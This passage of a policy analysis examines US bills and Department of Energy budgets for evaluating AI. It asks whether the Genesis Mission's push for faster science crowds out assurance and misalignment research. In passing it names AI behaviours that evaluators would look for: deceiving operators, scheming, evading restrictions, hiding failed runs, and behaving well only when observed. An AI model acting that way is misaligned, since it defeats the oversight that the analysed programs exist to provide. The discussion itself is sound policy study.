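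The bill authorizes no money. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's bill tracker, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, still listed that as the latest action in June 2026. Digital Policy Alert listed the bill as under deliberation in July. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* contrasted the proposal with Trump's move away from a safety-centered approach to AI. That move may be part of the reason the bill has not advanced.

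### The Department of Energy AI Act of 2024

The earlier bill, the *Department of Energy AI Act* (U.S. Senate), would have funded FASST, DOE's planned AI program. It defines alignment as research that "aims to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions". DOE would have had three years to set up research on alignment and on AI risks, reliability, safety and trustworthiness. This is the clearest instruction to study misalignment in any of these bills, and it would have covered models that DOE built.

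The bill would also have required the Secretary to run a program to evaluate and reduce AI risks, in consultation with the heads of five other agencies and departments, including Commerce. The program would have started with a taxonomy of the risks that matter to DOE's missions. Most of the seven required entries concern misuse, such as help with nuclear weapons or malware. Two concern the AI's own behavior: its ability to deceive a human operator or work against the operator's goals, and its ability to act autonomously "in ways that conflict with human intentions".

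These provisions were more specific about research than Hawley and Blumenthal's, but weaker in other ways. Companies didn't have to submit models. The bill set no deadline for the taxonomy and didn't describe what DOE should do with it.

The bill also reserved at least $240 million of its $2.4 billion a year for eight AI research centers and another $240 million for education and training, and it required DOE to hire at least 500 researchers. It reserved nothing for the risk program or for alignment. The centers would have worked on "safe and trustworthy deployment", so some might have studied reliability, but their stated goals were to apply AI to national problems and keep the country competitive.

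The Senate energy committee published a later version that kept both entries on the AI's own behavior. It added vulnerability to data theft or tampering, and any unforeseen risk the Secretary might identify. It also dropped the guaranteed money for the centers and the $2.4 billion clause from that part of the bill. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the bill as defunct in its entry *Department of Energy AI Act*.

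### Would a Genesis law include assurance?

Darío Gil, the Mission's director, wants Congress to make it permanent. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported in June 2026 that he was discussing a bipartisan law with members of both chambers. The only bill that would clearly make the Mission permanent is the GENESIS Act, *H.R. 6360* (U.S. House, 2025), which Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, introduced eight days after Trump signed the order.

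The bill would give the order "the force and effect of law". According to PolicySoup's *GENESIS Act*, this would apply despite any other law or executive order. A later president could not cancel the Mission by executive order alone, the way Trump cancelled Biden's order on safe AI. The Mission does not address the reliability of AI, and the bill adds nothing on assurance. The Office of Rep. Mike Kennedy's *Rep. Kennedy Introduces GENESIS Act to Accelerate Scientific Discovery Through Artificial Intelligence* presents the bill's aims as discovery, national security and staying ahead in the AI race.

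In January 2026 the bill had two Republican cosponsors and no Democratic ones, according to AIP's *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act*. It was still in committee in June. If Gil gets the bipartisan law he wants, it will probably come from a different bill, whose drafters could add a duty to report failed predictions or incidents with agents.

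Other bills from 2026 would mostly place AI evaluation at the Commerce Department. The *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House, 2026), from the California Democrat Ted Lieu, would establish CAISI by law and have its director coordinate with the Secretary of Energy and four other officials. The bill would not require companies to share anything, and no agency could use what they shared to regulate them. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would also establish CAISI. It would give DOE a joint testbed for using AI to find and make new materials, rather than for testing AI.

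| Bill | Who would evaluate AI | Loss of control | Duties on companies | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOE AI Act, 2024 | DOE | Deception and conflict with human intentions are on the risk list | None | $2.4 billion a year at first, with no set share for risk |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | DOE | Defined, with scheming | Compulsory disclosure, with fines | None |
| GENESIS Act, 2025 | Nobody | Absent | None | None |
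| American Leadership in AI Act, 2026 | CAISI | Absent from the duties of CAISI | None | $10 million for CAISI in 2027 |

Two other bills would give DOE new AI-related work, but their stated purposes are biological. The *Homestake AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) is about sequencing the genomes of organisms that live in extreme conditions, and AIP's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* describes a central resource for biological data.

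### The White House initiatives of autumn 2026

Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of this is a task for DOE, though a company could in principle ask a laboratory to act as its auditor.

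On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. It isn't clear what part, if any, DOE will have in it. Axios reported that the dialogue with China that the White House announced on 25 September includes a channel for AI incidents. The laboratories have no known role in it.

The Department of Energy uses "Super Intelligence" to mean ordinary AI. Hawley and Blumenthal use "artificial superintelligence" to mean a system that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and could change itself in ways that escape human control. A DOE program with "Super Intelligence" in its title may therefore have nothing to do with the risks their bill addresses.

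### The case for DOE

DOE can hold sensitive material, such as model weights, that most evaluators can't. A company that had to hand over its weights would want them on secure computers, and the NNSA laboratories already run AI models in classified settings. Cleared specialists could also test for misuse and loss of control together, for example by checking whether an agent working with nuclear information tries to get around its restrictions.

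Its computers would also help find rare failures. If each of the 30,000 runs needed to catch a one-in-10,000 failure took one node an hour, 1,000 nodes would finish in 30 hours, while a small evaluator with 10 nodes would need about four months.

The best argument for having DOE study loss of control may be its laboratories' experience of judging dangerous systems that they can't fully test. Livermore and Los Alamos review each other's assessments of nuclear weapons. The directors of the weapons laboratories also give their own yearly assessments, which the Secretaries of Energy and Defense must by law pass to the President unchanged. Similar rules for AI would make it harder for an official to soften an unwelcome result.

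The laboratories have also worked on verifying international agreements. In 1988, American and Soviet teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. This experience could help with the international part that MIRI found missing from the bill, although a training run is much easier to hide than an explosion.

DOE could also take a smaller role in which its laboratories only help set hazard levels, as *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes. This would let the government use the laboratories' experience without making DOE responsible for testing every large model.

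### The case against

DOE has no program on misalignment and few if any scientists who have published on the subject. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, DOE could have as few as 270 days between setting up the program and submitting a plan based on its results. It would have to recruit specialists in that time without new money.

Supporters could reply that NNSA also had little experience with language models before 2024, yet within about a year and a half it had tested Claude and helped Anthropic build a classifier. But NNSA's staff already knew which nuclear information was dangerous and only had to learn how to get it out of a model, whereas nobody has an equally good list of the signs of scheming. The bill's outside assessors could supply some of the missing skill, and DOE could pay nonprofit evaluators to do the early work.

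The program would also have to measure effects on civil liberties, economic competition and labor markets. Weapons physicists have no particular advantage there.

A more serious problem is that DOE wants AI to succeed. In December 2025 it described its laboratories' expertise and computers as a foundation for "winning the AI race". In a letter to Secretary Chris Wright that the U.S. House (2026) published in April, members of Congress called the Mission a declaration that the country intended to win a "race for dominance" in AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy.

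Wilkinson reports that companies have committed $2.5 billion to the Mission in computing, access to models and other support. Some of them would have to submit their systems to DOE for testing. If the program found that a popular model deceived its operators, DOE would have to consider removing it from its own Platform, which would inconvenience the scientists using it and strain relations with the company.

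DOE would also duplicate some of CAISI's work. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill doesn't mention CAISI or the Commerce Department, so a developer could face two sets of government tests on the same model, one voluntary and one compulsory. A second opinion is useful when the stakes are high, as the weapons laboratories' reviews of each other's work show, but two small groups of testers might each be unable to examine a frontier model properly. It would probably be better for CAISI to work with the companies and do general testing while the laboratories did classified work and long-term research. The government already separates testing for nuclear risks from other AI testing in a similar way.

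### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress has dealt with this kind of conflict before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible both for encouraging civilian nuclear power and for protecting the public from it. The AEC's laboratories did the safety research, and its regulators used the results to license reactors.

The dispute over emergency cooling showed what could go wrong. If a pipe breaks, a reactor needs a backup supply of water to keep its fuel from melting. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the backup water never reached the simulated core. The Atomic Energy Commission issued interim rules. At public hearings that began in 1972, laboratory scientists testified that they doubted the rules were safe enough. The final rules lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the fuel's metal casing from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

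Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing, while another agency, which became part of DOE in 1977, took the laboratories, weapons and reactor development. DOE is therefore the successor to the half of the AEC that promoted nuclear technology, and a law making it the evaluator of AI would bring back part of the combination of promotion and regulation that Congress broke up.

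The comparison is sound on the conflict of interest but weaker on other points. The AEC could refuse a license, whereas DOE could not block a release because of a bad test result, at least until Congress acted on the oversight plan. The AEC also knew more about reactors than almost any company, because the government had developed the technology. With AI, the companies know the most, and an evaluator that works closely with them may learn things that a more distant one would miss.

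The laboratories kept doing safety research after the split. The NRC still pays them for much of its technical work, but it chooses the questions and decides what to do about the answers. CAISI or a new regulator could hire them in the same way to study loss of control. Separation alone may not be enough, though, because the commission that investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had persisted in the NRC.

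The hearings on emergency cooling made the scientists' doubts public while the AEC was still both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has no equivalent to those hearings. DOE would test in secret, give its reports to the developers and send its plan to Congress, but would not have to publish any of it.

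## Does the focus on faster science crowd out assurance and misalignment research?

The Genesis Mission has probably not taken money away from research on whether scientific AI models can be trusted. It couldn't have taken any from misalignment research, because DOE had no program for it. The Mission has drawn proposals and attention toward faster science, though, and DOE's spending on one program that tests AI systems is falling.

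Crowding out means that one line of research loses money, people or computing time because another takes them. A falling share of spending does not prove that this has happened. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million on AI, including $5 million on assurance, and a new program raises those sums to $300 million and $8 million. Assurance falls from 5 percent of the total to under 3 percent, even though its funding has grown. Assurance researchers may still be worse off, because they have about three times as much AI to check.

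| Channel | Evidence that would show crowding out |
|---|---|
| Money | Assurance budgets shrink while DOE moves the money to Genesis |
| Staff | Scientists leave assurance work for Genesis projects |
| Computing time | Assurance projects lose time on DOE's machines to Genesis projects |
| Selection criteria | Reviewers reject sound assurance proposals because they promise no speedup |
| Official vocabulary | Words such as "safety" disappear from DOE's documents, and then the work they described ends |

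### Which Genesis money is new?

Trump's order committed no money, so DOE had to find it elsewhere. Some came from the tax and spending law of July 2025. Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, an article for the American Institute of Physics (AIP), reports that the law added $150 million for DOE to work toward self-improving AI models, mainly by cleaning and preparing scientific data, and another $115 million for NNSA. Congress provided this $265 million on top of the regular yearly budget. Zhang does not list assurance among the purposes, although well-documented data do make a model easier to check.

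The rest came mostly from the regular budget. According to DOE's announcement of the $320 million round, reproduced in insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science*, "other DOE appropriations" paid for part of it. Even if DOE put the whole $150 million into that round, regular appropriations covered more than half. Lockwood lists $79 million for SciDAC, an older program that pairs scientists with computing specialists, and $16 million for DIII-D, a fusion experiment in San Diego. He says DOE "recolored" this money as Genesis funding. Zhang also found that DOE first opened some of the competitions in 2024.

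The origin of the $293 million for the research competition is harder to trace. Lockwood understands that DOE took it from its program offices' research budgets and is now making them compete to win it back, but he cites no document for this. In an interview published on 20 November 2026, Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The disagreement may be partly about what counts as diverting funds. Gil can say that the money stays in science because a physicist who wins a Genesis grant is still doing physics, but a mathematician whose program shrank and whose application failed has lost funding.

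The Institute for Progress reports that some Genesis money came out of the funds that laboratories direct themselves. This matters more for misalignment research than the sums do, because if Genesis projects are using up those funds, they are competing for the most likely source of money for a misalignment team. The Institute doesn't give the amount.

Skinner (2026), writing for the innovation-policy group SSTI, says DOE's 278 projects share up to $5 billion, but the White House used that figure for the commitments of more than 15 agencies.

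### The Office of Science, fiscal 2025 to 2027

The federal fiscal year starts on 1 October, so fiscal 2026 began eight weeks before Trump signed the order. Each spring the administration requests a budget, and Congress then decides what to enact. The table combines figures from the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) with the tally of AI spending in DOE's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

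| Millions of dollars | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Science | 8,240 | 8,250 | 7,139 | about 8,530 |
| of which computing program | 1,036 | 1,116 | 1,104 | about 1,180 |
| of which biology and environment | 870 | 854 | 396 | 800 |
| AI spending, Office of Science | 274 | 373 | 370 | not stated |
| AI spending, computing program | 90 | 117 | 119 | not stated |
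| New Office of AI and Quantum | none | none | 1,200 | none |

AI spending crowded out little other science in fiscal 2026. The Office of Science's AI spending rose by $99 million while its total budget rose by $10 million, leaving about $89 million, or 1.1 percent, less for everything else. This may overstate the loss, because DOE counts a fusion project that uses machine learning as AI, and some scientists may be doing much the same work as before under a new label.

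The 2027 request would have gone much further. The offices that report to Gil would together have received $116 million more than in 2026, but the Office of Science would have lost $1.1 billion while the new Office of AI and Quantum gained $1.2 billion. That $1.2 billion would mainly have supported three AI supercomputers, Lux, Equinox and Solstice, at Oak Ridge and Argonne (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*).

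Official accounts of that $1.2 billion differ. The House Science Committee describes it as money reallocated from the Office of Science. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026), it would have come from unspent funds under the 2021 infrastructure law. Zhang reports that Congress had set those funds aside for hydrogen projects. If the second account is right, DOE would not have taken the money directly from research, but scientists would still have had less to spend on research while the department spent more on machines.

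Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion, according to Wilkinson, and the House bill would increase the Office of Science's budget. A year earlier, the administration requested $7.09 billion for the office for 2026, a cut of almost 14 percent, according to the DOE Office of Science's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief*, but Congress provided $8.25 billion. In a draft released in November 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. The ceiling would modestly protect other work by limiting how much regular research money DOE could move to the Mission. As of 23 November, Congress had not agreed on a final bill.

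DOE also cancelled grants in 2025. Zhang reports that at a hearing that December, Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, said the administration had terminated billions of dollars in grants and "fired world-class scientists". These cancellations are poor evidence that Genesis displaced assurance research. DOE announced the largest round, worth about $7.5 billion, in October, before the Genesis order, and those grants came from its energy technology offices, not the Office of Science.

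### The budgets that pay for assurance

Assurance has no budget line of its own, but three entries in DOE's AI tally cover some of it.

The first is the computing program, which sponsors the competition's trust topics and much of DOE's applied mathematics. Its AI spending rose by 30 percent in 2026, and its other spending rose too. In the 2027 request, DOE explicitly commits to assurance, saying the program will expand research on "methods to benchmark, verify, and validate emerging AI capabilities", but it doesn't say how much it will spend on this. Zhang reports that the same request would cut the program's mathematics and computing research to make room for supercomputers, quantum science and AI. Uncertainty quantification belongs largely to mathematics, so DOE could spend more on AI, including AI evaluation, and less on the people who develop error estimates.

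NNSA's nonproliferation office pays for nuclear-related tests of AI models. Its AI spending rose from $47.9 million in 2025 to $51.5 million in 2026, and DOE requested $52.4 million for 2027. Part of the 2027 request would pay for a repeatable way of assessing how AI could advance an adversary's nuclear capability. The totals give no sign that faster science is crowding out this work, but they also include AI for detecting foreign weapons programs, so the amount spent on testing models is unclear.

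DOE's office for energy cybersecurity is the exception. It leads the AI Assurance Testbed at Livermore and runs the AI-FORTS program, which includes Sandia's tests of AI on simulated infrastructure. Its AI spending fell from $33.5 million in 2025 to $25.5 million in 2026, and DOE requested $17.8 million for 2027, 47 percent less than in 2025. DOE says AI-FORTS is continuing at "slightly" lower funding than in 2025, so other projects may be absorbing much of the cut. DOE also plans to keep investing in the testbed while doing more to counter hostile uses of AI. The funding decline is the best documented in any assurance program, but nothing in the budget links it to Genesis, and the office does not report to Gil.

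Most of this money supports checks on scientific models and infrastructure, or tests for misuse. None of the descriptions in DOE's tally mentions misalignment, deception or loss of control. Readers can easily mistake growth in assurance for growth in misalignment research. Keeping a grid model's errors below 2 percent is useful assurance work, but it would not show whether an AI agent using that model hides its failed runs.

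### Staff and computing time

There is little evidence that Genesis has pulled people out of assurance, and the known moves have been into it. Nathan Hodas, who was on the government's testing taskforce in 2024, now leads SAFE and co-leads BASE. The more plausible risk is that a few qualified people have too many jobs. Federal managers face the same problem. Zhang reports that Hal Finkel, the computing program's acting head, also leads key parts of the Mission. His office sponsors research on trustworthy AI, but his second job depends on rapid results.

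Laboratories may also have to choose which outside work to staff. Skinner reports that the Pentagon is building a biosecurity computing environment with Livermore, with $30 million in fiscal 2026 and a projected $150 million in 2027. If only a tenth of the 2027 sum paid for Livermore staff, at $500,000 a person, it would support 30 people, nearly twice as many as are listed for SAFE and EVAL combined. Livermore could hire new staff for the project, but both the project and an assurance testbed need people who know how to run large AI systems securely.

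According to UA.News, DOE will spend $20 million to start a fellowship in 2027 for 100 doctoral students, who will train in AI alongside their own science. DOE also wants to shorten the degree from six or seven years to four. Students trained in both fields could become excellent evaluators of scientific AI, but a four-year limit may discourage them from spending a year finding out why a model fails.

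Computing time would be the easiest resource to measure, because DOE's supercomputers record who uses them. But there seems to be no public breakdown that separates assurance from other work, so people outside DOE can't tell whether assurance projects wait longer for computing time. Oak Ridge did use Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, to search language models for weaknesses, so at least some security research gets time on the best machines.

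Tests of agents seem unlikely to run short of computing time. If each of the 30,000 runs needed to catch a one-in-10,000 failure occupied one AI chip for ten hours, the test would use 300,000 chip-hours. By Lockwood's figures, Lux will have about 10,000 chips, which could supply almost 88 million chip-hours a year, so the test would take about a third of 1 percent. Retraining a large model to study how a bad goal develops would take more computing time. If it used 2,000 chips for a month, it would take about 1.6 percent of the year's supply.

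A different shortage could arise in 2027 if DOE has to run the new supercomputers without the $1.2 billion it requested. The department would have to pay for power and staff from other budgets or use the machines less. Because the computing program already runs DOE's large open supercomputers, the money could come from its research grants, including those on trustworthy AI.

### What applicants have to promise

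Scientists usually write proposals to fit the available funding. In its request, the Department of Energy asked for teams that would "accelerate scientific discovery" with new AI models. Better predictions also count as an AI advantage, but a team that checks its model thoroughly may report a smaller speedup, as the alloy example showed.

The competition drew more than 5,000 applications. Gil told Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that it was about two and a half times the size of DOE's next largest. Lockwood notes that DOE took the highly unusual step of inviting anyone interested to serve as a reviewer, probably because most of the usual reviewers had applied. If each application took 100 hours, which is a guess, scientists spent about 280 working years on them that they could not spend on anything else.

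The published descriptions of the winners also emphasize speed and scale. ExecutiveGov reports that, among the 12 large awards of October 2026, one project aims to cut chip design from months to minutes, another to free hundreds of research hours a year, and a third to make a database of RNA structures five times larger. It gives no error-rate targets, though the teams may well have set some in their proposals, which DOE has not published.

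None of this proves that reviewers turned down good work on assurance. The topic on cybersecurity for AI had its own focus areas, so its applicants competed mostly with each other rather than with fusion plant designers. An applicant with a new general method for estimating model error had no obvious place to submit it, unless it could be presented as part of a project on fluids, power grids or software. Misalignment researchers had no place to submit their work. Determining whether the criteria hurt assurance would require the rejected proposals and the reviewers' scores.

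### From "safety" to "Super Intelligence"

In 2024, DOE promised "safe, secure, trustworthy" models under FASST. Trump's Genesis Mission order dropped that aim and requires no assurance results.

Words about engineering quality, such as "reliable" and "validated", still appear in the December 2025 announcement, and DOE used similar ones in its 2027 budget. The work that DOE used to describe as safety, including the nuclear tests and the AI testbeds, has also continued. So for scientific models, the new vocabulary seems to have done little damage so far.

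The focus on faster science leaves less room for misalignment research, which the terms "reliable" and "validated" do not really cover. The Department of Energy also uses "Super Intelligence" for ordinary AI, which would make any grant on misalignment harder to find.

DOE's choice of measures probably matters more than how it describes the Mission. When a congressman asked Gil in December 2025 how to judge the Mission, he named computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, the models' ability to solve problems, and whether scientists adopt them, according to Zhang. Six months later, he included creating frontier models tailored to science among the outcomes, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). The listed measures partly reflect reliability, since a model's ability to solve problems depends partly on its accuracy.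 But an overconfident model that thousands of scientists use would do well on adoption, and neither list includes a measure of its mistakes.

### Who has criticized the Mission's priorities, and for what

DOE's leaders defend the emphasis on speed as a matter of national survival. Zhang reports that at the December 2025 hearing, Gil warned that an adversary who adopted these methods first would be "1,000x better", rather than 10 percent better. By November 2026 his main complaint was money. "We are limited by funding," he told Wilkinson.

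Republican committee chairs have supported him. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin*, Babin (2025) called the order timely for American science and technology and credited the 2025 tax law with helping to start the Mission. According to FASEB's *Washington Update*, in May 2026 Tom Cole, who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, listed support for Genesis among the merits of the House bill, but that bill included no money for the new AI office. Ross, the Democrat, was also enthusiastic about the Mission but objected that cuts elsewhere in DOE would weaken it.

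Laboratory directors have mostly welcomed the program. Norbert Holtkamp, who directs Fermilab, DOE's particle physics laboratory near Chicago, said in November 2026 that using shared resources more efficiently was the only way "to do more with less". In MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, he also said that the laboratories "have to use these tools". Directors depend on DOE for their budgets, so they are unlikely to attack its flagship program in public.

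Critics worry mainly about how Genesis will affect the rest of science. In late 2025 the journalist Adrian Cho quoted an anonymous observer of DOE who feared that the Office of Science would shrink and warned, "We can't abandon the rest of science." When DOE announced in March 2026 that it would merge its particle and nuclear physics programs, physicists said they expected Genesis to squeeze their budgets. Asad Ramzanali, a former chief of staff at the White House science office under Biden, argued in April that Genesis should be one part of a research portfolio, not a substitute for other agencies' work, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. In July, E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* described the funding as one of the clearest signs that the administration was moving research money toward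 AI.

IFP, also writing in the summer of 2026, wants fewer challenges, measurable goals and continued support for basic research that begins with scientists' own ideas. It suggests that the Mission could show how to evaluate whether a new scientific model suits a task better than a general-purpose one. Its recommendations do not otherwise address assurance, and none address misalignment. AIP's news service has followed the budget closely and reports the dispute without taking a side.

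None of these people argues that Genesis crowds out research on AI's own faults. The closest that laboratory scientists come to that argument is the Oak Ridge report of July 2026, which found that the work of verifying discoveries had fallen behind the work of proposing them, but its contributors did not blame the Mission's funding. It is unclear whether any AI safety group has made the argument. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute commented on Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, but their comments were about compulsory evaluation of AI companies' systems, not DOE's research budget.

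### Three replies

The Genesis Mission did not crowd out misalignment research in the strict sense, because DOE had no misalignment program to displace. Critics could still argue that it used up money and attention that might have started one, but the budget makes this doubtful. A five-person team at $2.5 million a year would cost less than 1 percent of the $293 million competition. DOE could have paid for the team without giving up any of its challenges, so it seems to have lacked an official who wanted the research.

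A second reply is that faster science creates demand for assurance, because a laboratory that lets AI agents run its instruments soon needs to know when to stop them. Some evidence supports this. Five of the Mission's early model teams asked for help with adversarial evaluation, and Argonne scientists designed a system for checking agents' claims because ordinary logs had become too long to audit. Demand is also growing outside DOE. According to Skinner, the National Science Foundation is spending $400 million over four years on 20 laboratories that AI can program. If those laboratories spent 2 percent of that on assurance, the $8 million would exceed the likely cost of all nine DOE projects on trustworthy AI.

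Demand does not always lead to funding, however. Only about 3 percent of the project titles in DOE's competition were about trustworthy AI, and the department's description of its 14 robotics awards doesn't mention safety. Demand is also stronger for some kinds of research than others. A scientist whose robot wastes a week on a bad recipe will fund better error estimates or a second measurement. She has much less reason to fund research on why an agent might behave well only when observed, because she may never notice the problem.

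The last reply is that assurance and acceleration can share tools and computers. Oak Ridge has already shown this with Photon, which grew out of software for training neural networks. Misalignment researchers could likewise use the Mission's equipment. With EVAL's test logs and the proposed Agent Run Records, they could count how often an agent exceeded its instructions across thousands of ordinary tasks, which few academic groups have the data to do.

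No laboratory appears to have published such a study so far. The equipment would make the research cheaper, but somebody would still have to propose it. The ModCon groups that control the harness and the logs work for a consortium whose main job is to deliver models.
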